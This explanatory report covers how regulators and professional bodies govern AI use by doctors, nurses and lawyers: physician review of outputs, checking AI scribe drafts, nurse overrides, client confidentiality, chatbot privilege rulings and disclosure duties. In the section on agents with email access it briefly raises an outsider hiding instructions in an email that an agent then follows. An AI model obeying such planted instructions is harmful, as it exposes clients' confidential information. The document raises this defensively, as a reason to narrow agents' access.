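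Most boards have done less. Sherman (2026), in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, reviewed the public minutes of 63 medical and osteopathic boards and found that 24 had put AI on their agendas since 2023. Sherman, a lawyer at the federation giving personal views, judged that most boards were still at the awareness stage.

The federation may soon change its advice. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026) describes a group that will reassess the 2024 policy and identify best practices for oversight and documentation. The group will pay particular attention to tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) describes how this issue became urgent when Utah allowed AI to renew prescriptions and the state's medical licensing board called for a suspension.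 Under Sherman's timeline, the group will report to the federation's delegates in April 2027.

### How closely must a doctor check?

The World Medical Association (WMA), a global federation of national medical associations, has the strictest standard. In an October 2025 statement, it calls for a "Physician-in-the-Loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect clinical care and keep final authority over them (WMA, 2025). For administrative tools, the WMA asks only for responsible use with appropriate human oversight.

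Under American Medical Association (AMA) policy, AI may not generate records, messages or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review, so a doctor has to look at every drafted note and reply to a patient. For clinical decisions, the AMA wants specified points at which a qualified physician can intervene. The physician should step in earlier in the patient's care when the potential harm is greater. A human should generally be able to override the tool, though the policy allows a few exceptions. The association adopted further policies on physician oversight at its 2026 annual meeting, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

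The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, released an ethics paper on August 31, 2026. The ACP (2026) argues that doctors must ground their use of AI in clinical integrity and professionalism. The paper is mainly about keeping doctors' judgment independent, and doctors may use an AI output only as one input to that judgment. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college would keep autonomous AI rare, limit it to decisions that are low in both risk and complexity, and still require a way to bring in a clinician.

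The college also treats deskilling, the loss of clinical skills through reliance on automation, as an ethical problem. It is concerned that doctors will no longer be able to catch the software's mistakes. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the college is especially worried about trainees and less experienced physicians. The AMA guards against the same danger by defining a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The WMA wants health care organizations to support refresher training, and it wants clinicians to be able to perform essential tasks when the software fails.

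These positions differ widely on software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the FDA authorized one such product, IDx-DR, which can report a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Under the WMA's definition, a physician would have to review each result before the clinic acted on it. But in the same statement the WMA accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability, and it doesn't explain how the two passages fit together. The ACP could accept the product if the decision is simple and low-risk enough and the clinic can call in a clinician. The AMA's general rule would require a human in the loop, but the AMA also anticipates autonomous diagnostic systems and wants their developers to accept liability for failures. The federation would probably advise a board to look closely at any doctor who relied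 on the product, because diagnosing disease is part of practicing medicine.

The WMA's rule would be very hard to follow in a hospital. Some software scores each patient's risk of getting worse and updates the score many times a day, so no physician could review every score. Hospitals usually set a threshold and alert staff only when a score rises above it. If a patient's score is wrongly low, staff get no alert and no one reviews the score, though it may still affect how often someone checks on that patient. To follow the rule, a hospital would have to count scores that trigger no alert as outputs too.

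Regulators in Australia, Britain and Canada make individual clinicians responsible for checking AI output but largely let them decide how. In 2024, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency and the national boards published joint guidance for all the professions they register, including nursing. The guidance says practitioners must apply human judgment to any AI output, even if the country's medical device regulator has approved the tool. At a minimum, they should read the product information on how the developer trained and tested the tool, what it is for and where they should not use it. Practitioners who use an AI scribe are responsible for checking that the record is accurate.

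Britain's General Medical Council relies on its general standards, *Good medical practice* (2024), which require doctors to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records. In Canada, provincial colleges issue their own advice. Alberta's college of physicians published advice in 2023 that makes the physician responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated patient records.

These regulators are closer to the American federation than to the WMA, because they require doctors to apply judgment, which lets a doctor spend two seconds on one output and ten minutes on another. That flexibility suits decision support, where a doctor can weigh the output as an opinion, better than it suits clinical notes, where other clinicians will treat each statement as a fact.

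### An AI scribe's draft, step by step

The federation wrote in 2024 that inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019. It sees AI scribes as a promising way to reduce burnout but says doctors must still review the records AI creates. The North Carolina Medical Board's (2018) position statement on documentation, amended in January 2026, calls for an accurate, current and complete record, so a draft with no errors can still fall short if it leaves something out. The statement makes the licensee responsible for the accuracy of notes produced with AI.

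In a hypothetical visit, a 58-year-old man comes in about his blood pressure and agrees to let an AI scribe record the conversation. The doctor measures his blood pressure and listens to his heart and lungs but does not examine his legs. On his way to the door, the man mentions that his chest felt tight twice last week when he climbed the stairs, and that the feeling went away when he rested.

The scribe's draft is fluent and well organized. It records the blood pressure correctly and adds "no swelling in the legs" under the physical examination. It does not mention the tight chest.

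Swollen legs can be a sign of heart failure, so the invented finding could falsely reassure the next doctor who reads the note. Chest tightness that comes with exertion and goes away with rest is a classic symptom of angina, which occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. If the note leaves out this symptom, a colleague who takes over the man's care may not know to investigate.

Before signing, the doctor should work through these checks:

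1. **Recall the visit before opening the draft.** The doctor lists the patient's complaints, the parts of the body examined and the decisions made. A few handwritten words are enough. If the doctor reads the draft first, its version may shape what the doctor remembers.
2. **Question every finding.** For each line of the examination, the doctor asks, "Did I do this, and is this what I found?" The doctor never examined the man's legs, so the line has to come out. If he is still in the clinic, the doctor could examine them and record the real result.
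3. **Look for what is missing.** The doctor compares the draft with the list from the first step and then with the transcript or recording, if the clinic keeps one. Remarks at the start and end of a visit deserve particular attention, because patients often raise a worry as they are leaving.
4. **Compare the details with the patient's chart.** The doctor checks drug names, doses, allergies, left and right, and whether a condition belongs to the patient or to a relative. A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.
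5. **Reconsider the plan.** Once the note includes the chest tightness, a plan to "recheck blood pressure in three months" is no longer adequate. The doctor needs to ask more about the symptom and decide how urgently to investigate it. If the man has gone home, someone has to call him that day.
6. **Sign the corrected version.** The signature adopts the whole note, including any line that the doctor skimmed.

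A doctor who reads the note carefully and remembers the visit can question the invented finding, because the sentence about the man's legs is on the page. Rereading the note won't reveal the missing chest tightness, because the text looks complete without it. To find that omission, the doctor needs another source, such as memory, the recording or the patient.

This distinction has limits. Someone who wasn't at the visit couldn't detect the invented finding either, because "no swelling in the legs" is an ordinary result. An omission also sometimes leaves an indirect clue. If the doctor had ordered a heart tracing, a reader might wonder why a routine blood pressure visit called for one.

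Some scribes link each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. These links make invented findings easier to catch, because the sentence about the man's legs would have no proper source. They don't help with omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To find the missing chest tightness, the doctor has to go through the transcript and check that each important statement is in the note. Lawyers have the same problem with a case that an AI research tool left out.

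Doctors often finish their notes hours after a visit, when they have seen many other patients and may find it harder to remember whether they examined a particular patient's legs. A clinic can help by giving doctors time to review each draft right after the visit and by keeping the transcript at least until they sign the note. Sherman suggests that boards consider asking for a record of what the tool produced and what the human changed. This record could show that a doctor regularly corrects drafts, though an unchanged note could mean either that the draft was good or that the doctor didn't read it carefully.

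### What nurses must do

Nurses use some of the same tools as doctors, including AI scribes and software that drafts messages. Hospitals also give them alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), scores for patients' risk of falling, and estimates of how much care each patient needs. Managers may use those estimates to decide how many nurses to put on a shift, so a wrong estimate can affect every patient on the ward.

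In *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022), the American Nurses Association says that AI adds to a nurse's knowledge and skill but does not replace them, and that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when the technology fails. The association's 2025 Code of Ethics gives nurses authority over nursing practice as well as responsibility for it. That authority matters because it is fair to hold people responsible for a decision only if they have some power to make it.

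State boards of nursing enforce their own rules, most of which apply whatever tool a nurse uses. The Texas Board of Nursing, for instance, requires nurses to accurately and completely document a patient's signs and symptoms, the care they gave and the patient's response. A Texas nurse who accepts an AI-drafted entry that omits a symptom could break that rule.

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, whose members are those boards, develops the national licensing exam and model rules but cannot discipline nurses. In 2019, it and the American Nurses Association issued joint guidelines that let nurses delegate certain tasks but never nursing judgment. Although the guidelines cover delegation to people, such as nursing assistants, the same limit would make sense for software. A nurse could let a tool collect and arrange a patient's vital signs but would still have to decide what they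 mean.

The International Council of Nurses, a federation of national nurses' associations, included AI in the 2021 revision of its code of ethics. Under the code, nurses should ensure that care remains centered on the person and that AI and devices such as care robots support human relationships without replacing them. This concern is broader than accuracy, because a tool could correctly calculate a patient's risk of falling and still make care worse if it led nurses to spend less time with the patient.

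A nurse who receives an AI-drafted handoff report at the start of a shift should compare it with the chart, ask the outgoing nurse about anything unclear, and then assess the patient. Nurses should check an alert, a risk score, or the absence of an alert against their own assessment of the patient. If a patient looks gray and confused but has a low sepsis score, the nurse should call for help, since the score would be a weak justification for waiting.

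The WMA's definition requires review by a licensed physician "rather than any user", and the AMA's qualified human must also be a physician. Read strictly, a nurse's review of a fall-risk score would not be sufficient under either standard, although assessing that risk is ordinary nursing work. The WMA used broader wording when it spoke for the World Health Professions Alliance, which represents nurses, dentists, pharmacists and physiotherapists as well as physicians. In WHPA's *EB158 Individual Statement*, it asked regulators to ensure that "licensed health professionals" keep final clinical authority. This wording fits hospital care better, because the professional who normally makes a decision would also review the AI's contribution to it.

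### When the employer's tool and the nurse disagree

Most nurses are employees, and few can refuse to use software that their hospital has built into its records system. Many hospitals also require staff to follow a protocol when the software issues an alert, so a nurse who disagrees and doesn't follow the alert is also going against hospital policy.

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article by Lisa Bannon, describes a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center who received an alert that a patient might have sepsis. The nurse was confident that the alert was wrong because the patient had leukemia, which can produce similar blood results. Hospital rules required the nurse to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, so the nurse drew the patient's blood.

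Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses. In the survey, 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% could override the decision themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to override it. The survey shows that some nurses have to act on outputs they think are wrong, but it is weak evidence of how common this is nationally, because the override percentages come from only about 250 nurses and the union campaigns on the issue.

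National Nurses United argues that nurses must be free to override an AI recommendation using their professional judgment, and that employers should bargain with them over new technology. The union also objects to software that scores how much care patients need. In its 2024 survey, about two-thirds of the nurses whose employers used such software said the scores did not match their own assessments.

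Hospitals have a reasonable argument for limiting overrides. Sepsis can kill within hours, and a protocol protects patients when a tired or inexperienced nurse dismisses a correct alert. Asking a doctor also provides a second opinion. The argument is strongest for steps that carry little risk, such as repeating vital signs, and weaker when the protocol itself could cause harm, for example by giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with a failing heart. In that situation, a nurse needs the power to stop the protocol, and a doctor needs to be available quickly.

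"Override" can also mean several things. A nurse may be able to write a disagreement in the chart but still have to carry out the protocol, or may be able to skip the protocol but not correct the score. If the score stays wrong, managers may keep using it to set staffing. A hospital that wants nurses to answer for their judgment should let them record a disagreement, skip the protocol, and correct the score. It should also record their reasons to find out whether the nurses or the software were right more often.

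Texas law already lets a nurse invoke "safe harbor" and ask for a review by other nurses if the nurse believes in good faith that an assignment would violate the duty to a patient. The law protects the nurse from retaliation by the employer and, if the nurse meets its conditions, from discipline by the nursing board. A nurse could probably use this process to challenge an order to follow an AI protocol, but it is slow for bedside decisions that must be made in minutes.

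## What client and patient information may go into an AI tool?

A lawyer may put a client's information into an AI tool after making reasonable efforts to find out what the vendor will do with it. If the tool learns from what people enter, the ABA also requires the client's informed consent. Federal health privacy law requires a vendor to sign a contract limiting what it does with identifiable patient information before it handles that information for a clinic.

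### How one client's secret can reach another

Model Rule 1.6 prohibits a lawyer from revealing information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work implicitly requires the disclosure, or one of a few exceptions applies. The rule covers much more than secrets, including even the fact that someone has consulted a divorce lawyer. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental or unauthorized disclosure.

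Lawyers have stored client files with outside companies for years. Generative AI adds the risk that the software will reuse what it receives. Some vendors train later versions of a model on customers' prompts, and researchers have shown that models sometimes repeat passages of their training text. Other tools keep earlier prompts and documents and search them when answering new questions, so information can resurface even if the model was never trained on it.

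Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's draft license agreement, with a confidential royalty of 4%, into a tool of this kind. Later, a colleague who represents a competitor asks the tool what royalty is usual in the industry. The answer includes the 4%, and the colleague passes it on without knowing where it came from. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 warns of such leaks even when only one firm's lawyers use the tool. The tool could also breach an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps certain lawyers in a firm away from a client's file.

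### What counts as informed consent

Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering any information about the client's case into a "self-learning" tool. A lawyer who asks for general ideas and enters nothing about the client doesn't need consent.

To get valid consent, the lawyer must explain why they want to use the tool and how it would help the case. They must also explain the specific risks, including what kinds of information they would disclose and how others might use it against the client. A general clause in an engagement letter, the contract a client signs when hiring a lawyer, is not enough.

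MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025) offers law firms a clause of this kind. The client agrees that the firm may use "AI-enabled tools" to record, transcribe and summarize calls, and agrees not to make their own recordings. The firm promises advance notice of each recording and access to the transcripts.

That may be adequate consent to being recorded. It would not satisfy Opinion 512 if the tool learned from the recordings, because the client would not know which company gets the audio, what the company does with it or how that could hurt the case. If the client is an employee suing over a dismissal, the lawyer could give a better explanation by naming the company and telling her in writing that the interviews will cover her medical history, that the company trains its software on the audio, that her former employer might try to obtain the recordings, and that transcripts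 would save several hours of fees. She might refuse. A lawyer who finds such an explanation awkward to write should probably choose another tool.

Opinion 512's consent rule depends on whether a tool learns from prompts. But a tool that never trains on prompts can still store them, let the vendor's staff read them or have weak security. The 2026 guidance from the State Bar of California covers these problems too, because it requires informed consent for any generative AI that may pose "material risks to confidentiality or security". The 2023 version included an instruction to anonymize client information, which the new version omits. Removing names does not fully protect clients, since a description of an unusual injury or a pending merger can still identify them.

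### Can a lawyer "reveal" something to a machine?

California's rule 1.6 also prohibits lawyers from revealing client confidences. It is unclear whether a lawyer has revealed anything if a document goes to a vendor's server and no person reads it.

Under the State Bar of California's June 2026 draft of a new comment, entering client information into an AI tool would often count as revealing it. "Reveal" would include exposing confidential information to a technological system if this creates a substantial risk that the information will be used in a way that conflicts with the lawyer's duty. The lawyer would consider how the technology works, whether it retains data or uses it for training, how secure it is, and whether unauthorized users or third parties could gain access.

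This definition doesn't require a leak. A lawyer who pasted a client's confession into a chatbot that trains on its users' chats could have revealed it even if the confession never appeared in anyone else's results. Uploading the same confession to a secure tool that deletes it immediately probably wouldn't count as revealing it. Cases in between would depend on how "substantial" is interpreted, and the State Bar's summary of the draft explains that word only through the list of factors.

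A federal court in Kansas has decided a similar question about a protective order, which limits what the parties to a lawsuit may do with each other's confidential documents. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes the ruling of December 2, 2026, in *Airbnb v. Tillman*. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account access to Airbnb's confidential files without first giving the written certification of safeguards that the order required. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert's report. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland found that he had violated the order.

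The decision interprets one court's order, so it doesn't settle what "reveal" means in an ethics rule. But its logic fits many agents, which run on the user's computer and send the text they read to a model on the vendor's servers. A file's contents can therefore reach the vendor even if the file stays in its folder.

### Agents with access to email and files

A lawyer decides what to paste into a chatbot, but an AI agent with standing access to the lawyer's mailbox may retrieve material from every case the lawyer handles, without the lawyer selecting it.

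In its 2026 guidance, the State Bar of California tells lawyers to carefully limit what an AI agent can access, monitor the agent, and match their diligence to how much it can access and do on its own. Lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own, including through emails, court filings and data transfers, without appropriate safeguards and human review.

Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to send Ms. Lee the latest draft of her settlement. The firm has two clients named Lee, and the agent attaches the wrong draft. If the agent can prepare the email but not send it, the lawyer has a chance to notice the error. Giving the agent access only to Ms. Lee's folder would prevent it. Narrow access also limits the damage if an outsider hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them.

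Giving an AI tool standing access to a mailbox also makes informed consent harder to get. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer should describe the kinds of information that will go into a self-learning tool, which in this case means everything in the mailbox. One client's consent can't cover the other clients whose messages are in the same mailbox.

### Are a client's own chats privileged?

The duty of confidentiality restricts what a lawyer discloses. Attorney-client privilege is much narrower and protects a client from being forced to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. For example, a witness's phone number in a lawyer's file is confidential but usually not privileged. A separate protection, called work product, covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

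Clients now often discuss their legal problems with chatbots, and in 2026 several courts had to decide whether the other side could read those chats. In the best-known case, *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that the government could. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had learned that he was the target of an investigation. He used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to write reports on his possible defense, and later shared them with his lawyers. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

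Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone was enough to defeat the claim. The chats were also not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought Heppner's purpose was a closer question but found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterward did not make them privileged. Even if some of what he typed had come from his lawyers in privileged conversations, he gave up the privilege by entering it.

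The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. The judge suggested that the privilege analysis might have been different if his lawyers had told him to use Claude, because it could then arguably have served the same role as a professional assisting them.

Other courts have protected chats as work product. On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, refused to make a self-represented woman hand over material about her use of AI. Giving a document to an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, but it ends work product protection only if the document goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. Patti reasoned that using ChatGPT did neither, since such programs are "tools, not persons".

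Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) took the same view in March in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a Colorado employment case. The federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by a party's lawyer, and the plaintiff, Archie Morgan, was representing himself. She also disagreed that a vendor's access to chats destroys all expectation of privacy, because the same argument would apply to anyone with a Gmail account. Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with the defendant's confidential documents.

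Two state courts then ruled on AI chat records in June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a Texas ruling that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations can qualify as work product. The plaintiff still had to disclose which of the documents exchanged in the lawsuit it had shared with the tool, according to the National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026). A day later, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man representing himself, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*. In *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) see the June rulings as a break with *Heppner*.

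These decisions can protect work product, but they don't make conversations with a chatbot privileged. Work product protection requires a lawsuit that is already underway or expected. A business owner who asks a chatbot whether a tax plan is legal, long before any dispute, could claim only attorney-client privilege, the argument that failed in *Heppner*. Trial courts made all of these rulings, and none binds courts elsewhere.

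Under a proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion, mostly about AI agents, lawyers would tell clients that the prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside provider may not be privileged (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). A bar committee was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

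The warning is easy to give and should come at the first meeting, because a worried client may consult a chatbot that same evening. It would be more useful if the lawyer also told the client to ask before using AI on the case, since *Heppner* left open whether a lawyer's direction could make the chats privileged.

### Recording a conversation

An AI notetaker records remarks that nobody would have written down and usually sends the audio to a vendor. The New York City Bar Association addressed these tools in Formal Opinion 2025-6 on December 22, 2025. *Aligning Microsoft Tools With NYC Bar AI Recording Guidance* (Kaliner, Tully and Collins, 2026) says the opinion covers recording by both lawyers and clients. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists a lawyer's main duties as getting the client's consent before recording, checking the AI's transcripts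 and summaries for accuracy, and keeping them confidential.

FMG Law's *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney-Client Conversations* traces the consent requirement to an older ethical rule against recording people without their agreement. The firm adds that AI, unlike a tape recorder, can draw inferences from what it captures. The ethical duty is stricter than New York's criminal law, which lets people secretly record their own conversations. California and some other states generally require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

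A client who has agreed to a recording can still feel inhibited by it. 2Civility, the website of the Illinois commission on lawyers' professionalism, warns that when a conversation is recorded, clients may hold back sensitive details and lawyers may be less willing to think out loud or admit weaknesses in a case. The simplest remedy is to switch the tool off for the difficult part of the conversation.

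In August 2026 the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) addressed calls with people who are not clients, which would include witnesses and opposing lawyers. A lawyer generally owes them no duty of confidentiality, but a recorded witness interview is still information about the client's case, so the lawyer has to protect it for the client's sake.

Other people on a call may also use AI notetakers. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes a complaint that Granola's notetaking bot joined video calls without participants' knowledge, and litigation claiming that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations. If such claims are true, someone else's software could record a lawyer's conversation or use it for training, even if the lawyer has chosen every tool carefully. Lawyers should ask at the start of a call whether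 anyone is using an AI notetaker.

### What a medical vendor must promise

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA, applies to health insurers and to most clinics and hospitals. A company that handles identifiable patient information on their behalf is a "business associate" and must sign a written contract before it receives any. An AI scribe vendor normally falls into this category. Among other things, the vendor must agree to:

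- use and disclose the information only as the contract or the law allows
- protect electronic records with the safeguards that HIPAA's security rule requires
- report breaches and other unauthorized uses to the clinic
- hold its subcontractors to the same limits, including any company whose AI model it uses
- return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if feasible

Federal regulators can also penalize the vendor directly. An ordinary consumer chatbot account doesn't come with the contract HIPAA requires for vendors that handle patient information, so a doctor who pastes an identifiable patient note into one has probably broken the law, even with training switched off in the settings. The same applies to a nurse who uses a personal account to tidy up a handoff report. The hospital signs the contracts with vendors, so nurses should use only the tools it has approved for patient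 information.

Deleting the patient's name isn't enough to avoid these rules. One way to de-identify a record under HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including the exact date of a visit. The other is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying the patient is very small.

A clinic's contract may allow the vendor to de-identify patient records. Once the records are de-identified, HIPAA no longer restricts what the vendor does with them, so the vendor could use them to train its software. A clinic that wants to prevent this has to say so in the contract.

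### Consent to an AI scribe

HIPAA generally lets a clinic share patient information with an AI scribe vendor without the patient's consent, because clinics may use and disclose information for treatment, payment and their own operations. But the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises doctors to get consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care, since information from the visit may go into the tool. The FSMB also advises them to explain how their tools use and share the data, and to know what security protects it.

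The federation doesn't specify whether consent must be written or how much detail the patient needs. Australia's regulators are more specific about scribes, advising practitioners to obtain informed consent and ideally note the patient's answer in the record. They also warn that recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime.

A note that the patient consented is useful only if it is true. A patient alleged in a proposed class action filed in November 2025 that Sharp HealthCare in San Diego used an AI scribe to record visits without proper consent, and that the resulting notes included false statements that patients had agreed. If a scribe inserts such a statement automatically, it is the medical equivalent of a boilerplate clause, and the doctor who signs the note adopts it.

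Before recording, a doctor could tell the patient that an outside company will process the audio, how long the company keeps it, and that refusing won't affect their care. The doctor should also offer to pause the recording in case the patient wants to discuss drug use or violence at home.

### Can a professional judge a vendor from its terms?

Under Opinion 512, lawyers should at least read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has. The State Bar of California wants lawyers to rely on more than "generalized marketing assurances" and suggests consulting technical experts when circumstances call for it. It also notes that people sometimes accept a vendor's terms just by using the product.

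A lawyer can rule out an unsuitable tool by reading its terms. The privacy policy that hurt Heppner's case was available to any user, and a lawyer who read it would have known not to enter client secrets under those terms.

But a vendor's terms show only what it has promised or reserved the right to do. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled users about privacy while people at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations. A lawyer could not have tested that allegation by reading the policy. Vendors can also change their terms, and courts can override them. In May 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted.

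A contract gives better protection than standard terms because the vendor usually can't change it alone. The order in *Morgan* sets out what such a contract should contain, at least for confidential documents in that case. The contract must prohibit the vendor from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model, and from disclosing them to third parties unless the service depends on it. Any third party that receives them must accept equivalent limits. The user must be able to have the information deleted, and must keep written documentation of all these protections.

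Morgan had proposed allowing any tool that worked in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and whose terms did not permit model training or review by the provider's staff. Dominguez Braswell found this inadequate, partly because security against intruders doesn't limit what the vendor may do. She acknowledged that her own version would rule out most free and cheap tools, and that people representing themselves might not be able to get or afford the business accounts that qualify. Solo lawyers and small clinics could have the same difficulty.

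Even a good contract does not guarantee that a vendor will protect patient information. HIPAA lets a clinic rely on the vendor's written assurances without monitoring the vendor's systems, though the clinic must act if it learns of a serious violation. In January 2025 the federal health department proposed requiring vendors to verify in writing every year that they had the necessary technical safeguards. The department apparently did not think the initial assurances were enough.

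"Reasonable efforts" is a standard for the professional's conduct and doesn't guarantee that information stays confidential. Under the comments to Model Rule 1.6, a leak does not violate the duty to safeguard information if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. The factors to consider include how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost. For a routine lease, reading the AI vendor's business contract carefully may be enough. The safer choice is often to leave an informant's name or an unfiled patent out of the prompt, because one leak could do irreversible harm and the lawyer can't inspect the vendor's systems.

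## When must clients, patients and courts be told that AI was used?

Lawyers and doctors have no general duty to announce every use of AI. A lawyer must tell a client who asks, and must raise the subject unprompted when AI will affect a significant decision or the fee. Courts disagree about whether they need to be told. New York's policy is that filers should not have to disclose AI use, while California's SB 574 will require lawyers to disclose it to courts from January 1, 2027. California also requires a notice on AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed them. Texas requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates.

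### What a lawyer must tell a client

Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to consult their clients about how they will pursue the client's goals and to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. The rule doesn't mention AI. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, the facts of each case determine whether the lawyer must disclose its use, and sometimes the lawyer need not say anything. The opinion does require disclosure or consultation in several situations:

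- The client asks how the lawyer did the work, or whether the lawyer used generative AI.
- The engagement agreement or the client's own guidelines for outside lawyers require disclosure.
- The lawyer wants to enter the client's information into a self-learning tool, which also requires informed consent.
- The use of AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee.
- The output will influence a significant decision, such as when a lawyer uses AI to predict the outcome of a lawsuit or help select a jury.
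- The client hired the lawyer for a particular skill or judgment, and using AI without the client's knowledge would break the agreement or defeat the client's reasonable expectations.

Suppose an employer is defending a lawsuit over a dismissal, and the former employee offers to settle for $200,000. The lawyer's AI software gives the employer a 70% chance of winning at trial, and the lawyer recommends rejecting the offer. The client should know that the 70% came from software, because a client would weigh it differently from an estimate by a lawyer who has tried fifty such cases. If the lawyer had used AI only to shorten a letter, the client would probably not need to know.

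According to the opinion, this rule exists because clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to a tool. But a lawyer who defers has already fallen short of the duty of competence, and telling the client doesn't fix that. The lawyer in the example still has to decide whether 70% is a sensible estimate.

"Influence" is also a broad word, since almost any research influences the advice that follows. The opinion narrows it with further considerations, including how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the case, and how much knowing about the tool would affect the client's confidence in the work. To apply the last one, lawyers must predict a client's reaction, and a lawyer who expects an awkward conversation has a motive to predict that the client won't care.

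An early general notice avoids much of this guesswork. Opinion 512 calls the engagement agreement a logical place for one. The Illinois ARDC, which registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, offers a sample notice that firms can adapt for their engagement papers or website, but it leaves each lawyer to judge how much to communicate. A general notice cannot replace a later conversation, because a client who read in January that the firm "may use AI tools" would not know in June that the 70% was a software estimate.

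### California's two drafts and New York's guideline

California's ethics committee has proposed two quite different comments to the state's rule 1.4. Under the first draft, released in March, lawyers had to tell the client when technology posed a "significant risk" or materially affected the scope of the work, its cost, how the lawyer did it or decision-making in the case (State Bar of California, 2026). They also had to give the client enough information to make informed decisions.

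The draft was stricter than it looks because it covered tools that materially affect the cost or manner of the work, as well as those that pose a "significant risk." A tool that cuts a research task from ten hours to two materially affects its cost, and perhaps its manner, even if the risk is trivial. Read literally, the draft would have required a conversation about most AI tools worth paying for.

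The committee removed both halves of the test in June. Under the version in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the duty to keep a client reasonably informed "includes evaluation of" what the lawyer needs to communicate about technology. Throughout the case, the lawyer considers how new the technology is, its risks and benefits, the scope of the work and the client's sophistication.

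The June draft tells lawyers to consider disclosure but not when to disclose. In the settlement example, the March draft would have required the lawyer to mention the software because the software affected the decision-making process. Under the June draft, a lawyer could conclude from the same facts that an experienced corporate client didn't need to be told. That conclusion would be hard to defend under the rule itself, which still requires lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make an informed decision. But the new comment would not help the lawyer see this, and Opinion 512's list of situations is more useful.

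In 2024, the New York State Bar Association's task force gave simpler advice, which was that lawyers should tell clients when they use AI tools in their cases. The guidelines the association approved in October 2026 cover "Communication, Disclosure, and Consent" in Guideline 4A, and cover fees and the recording of conversations separately. The association's term "material use" resembles the half of California's March test that depended on material effects. A New York lawyer's binding duty is still the state's own version of rule 1.4.

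### Courts that require disclosure

In May 2023, while a New York federal court was dealing with a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas began requiring a certificate from every lawyer who appeared before him. The lawyer had to attest either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Other judges wrote their own versions, including Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia, who ordered lawyers to disclose whether they had used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation.

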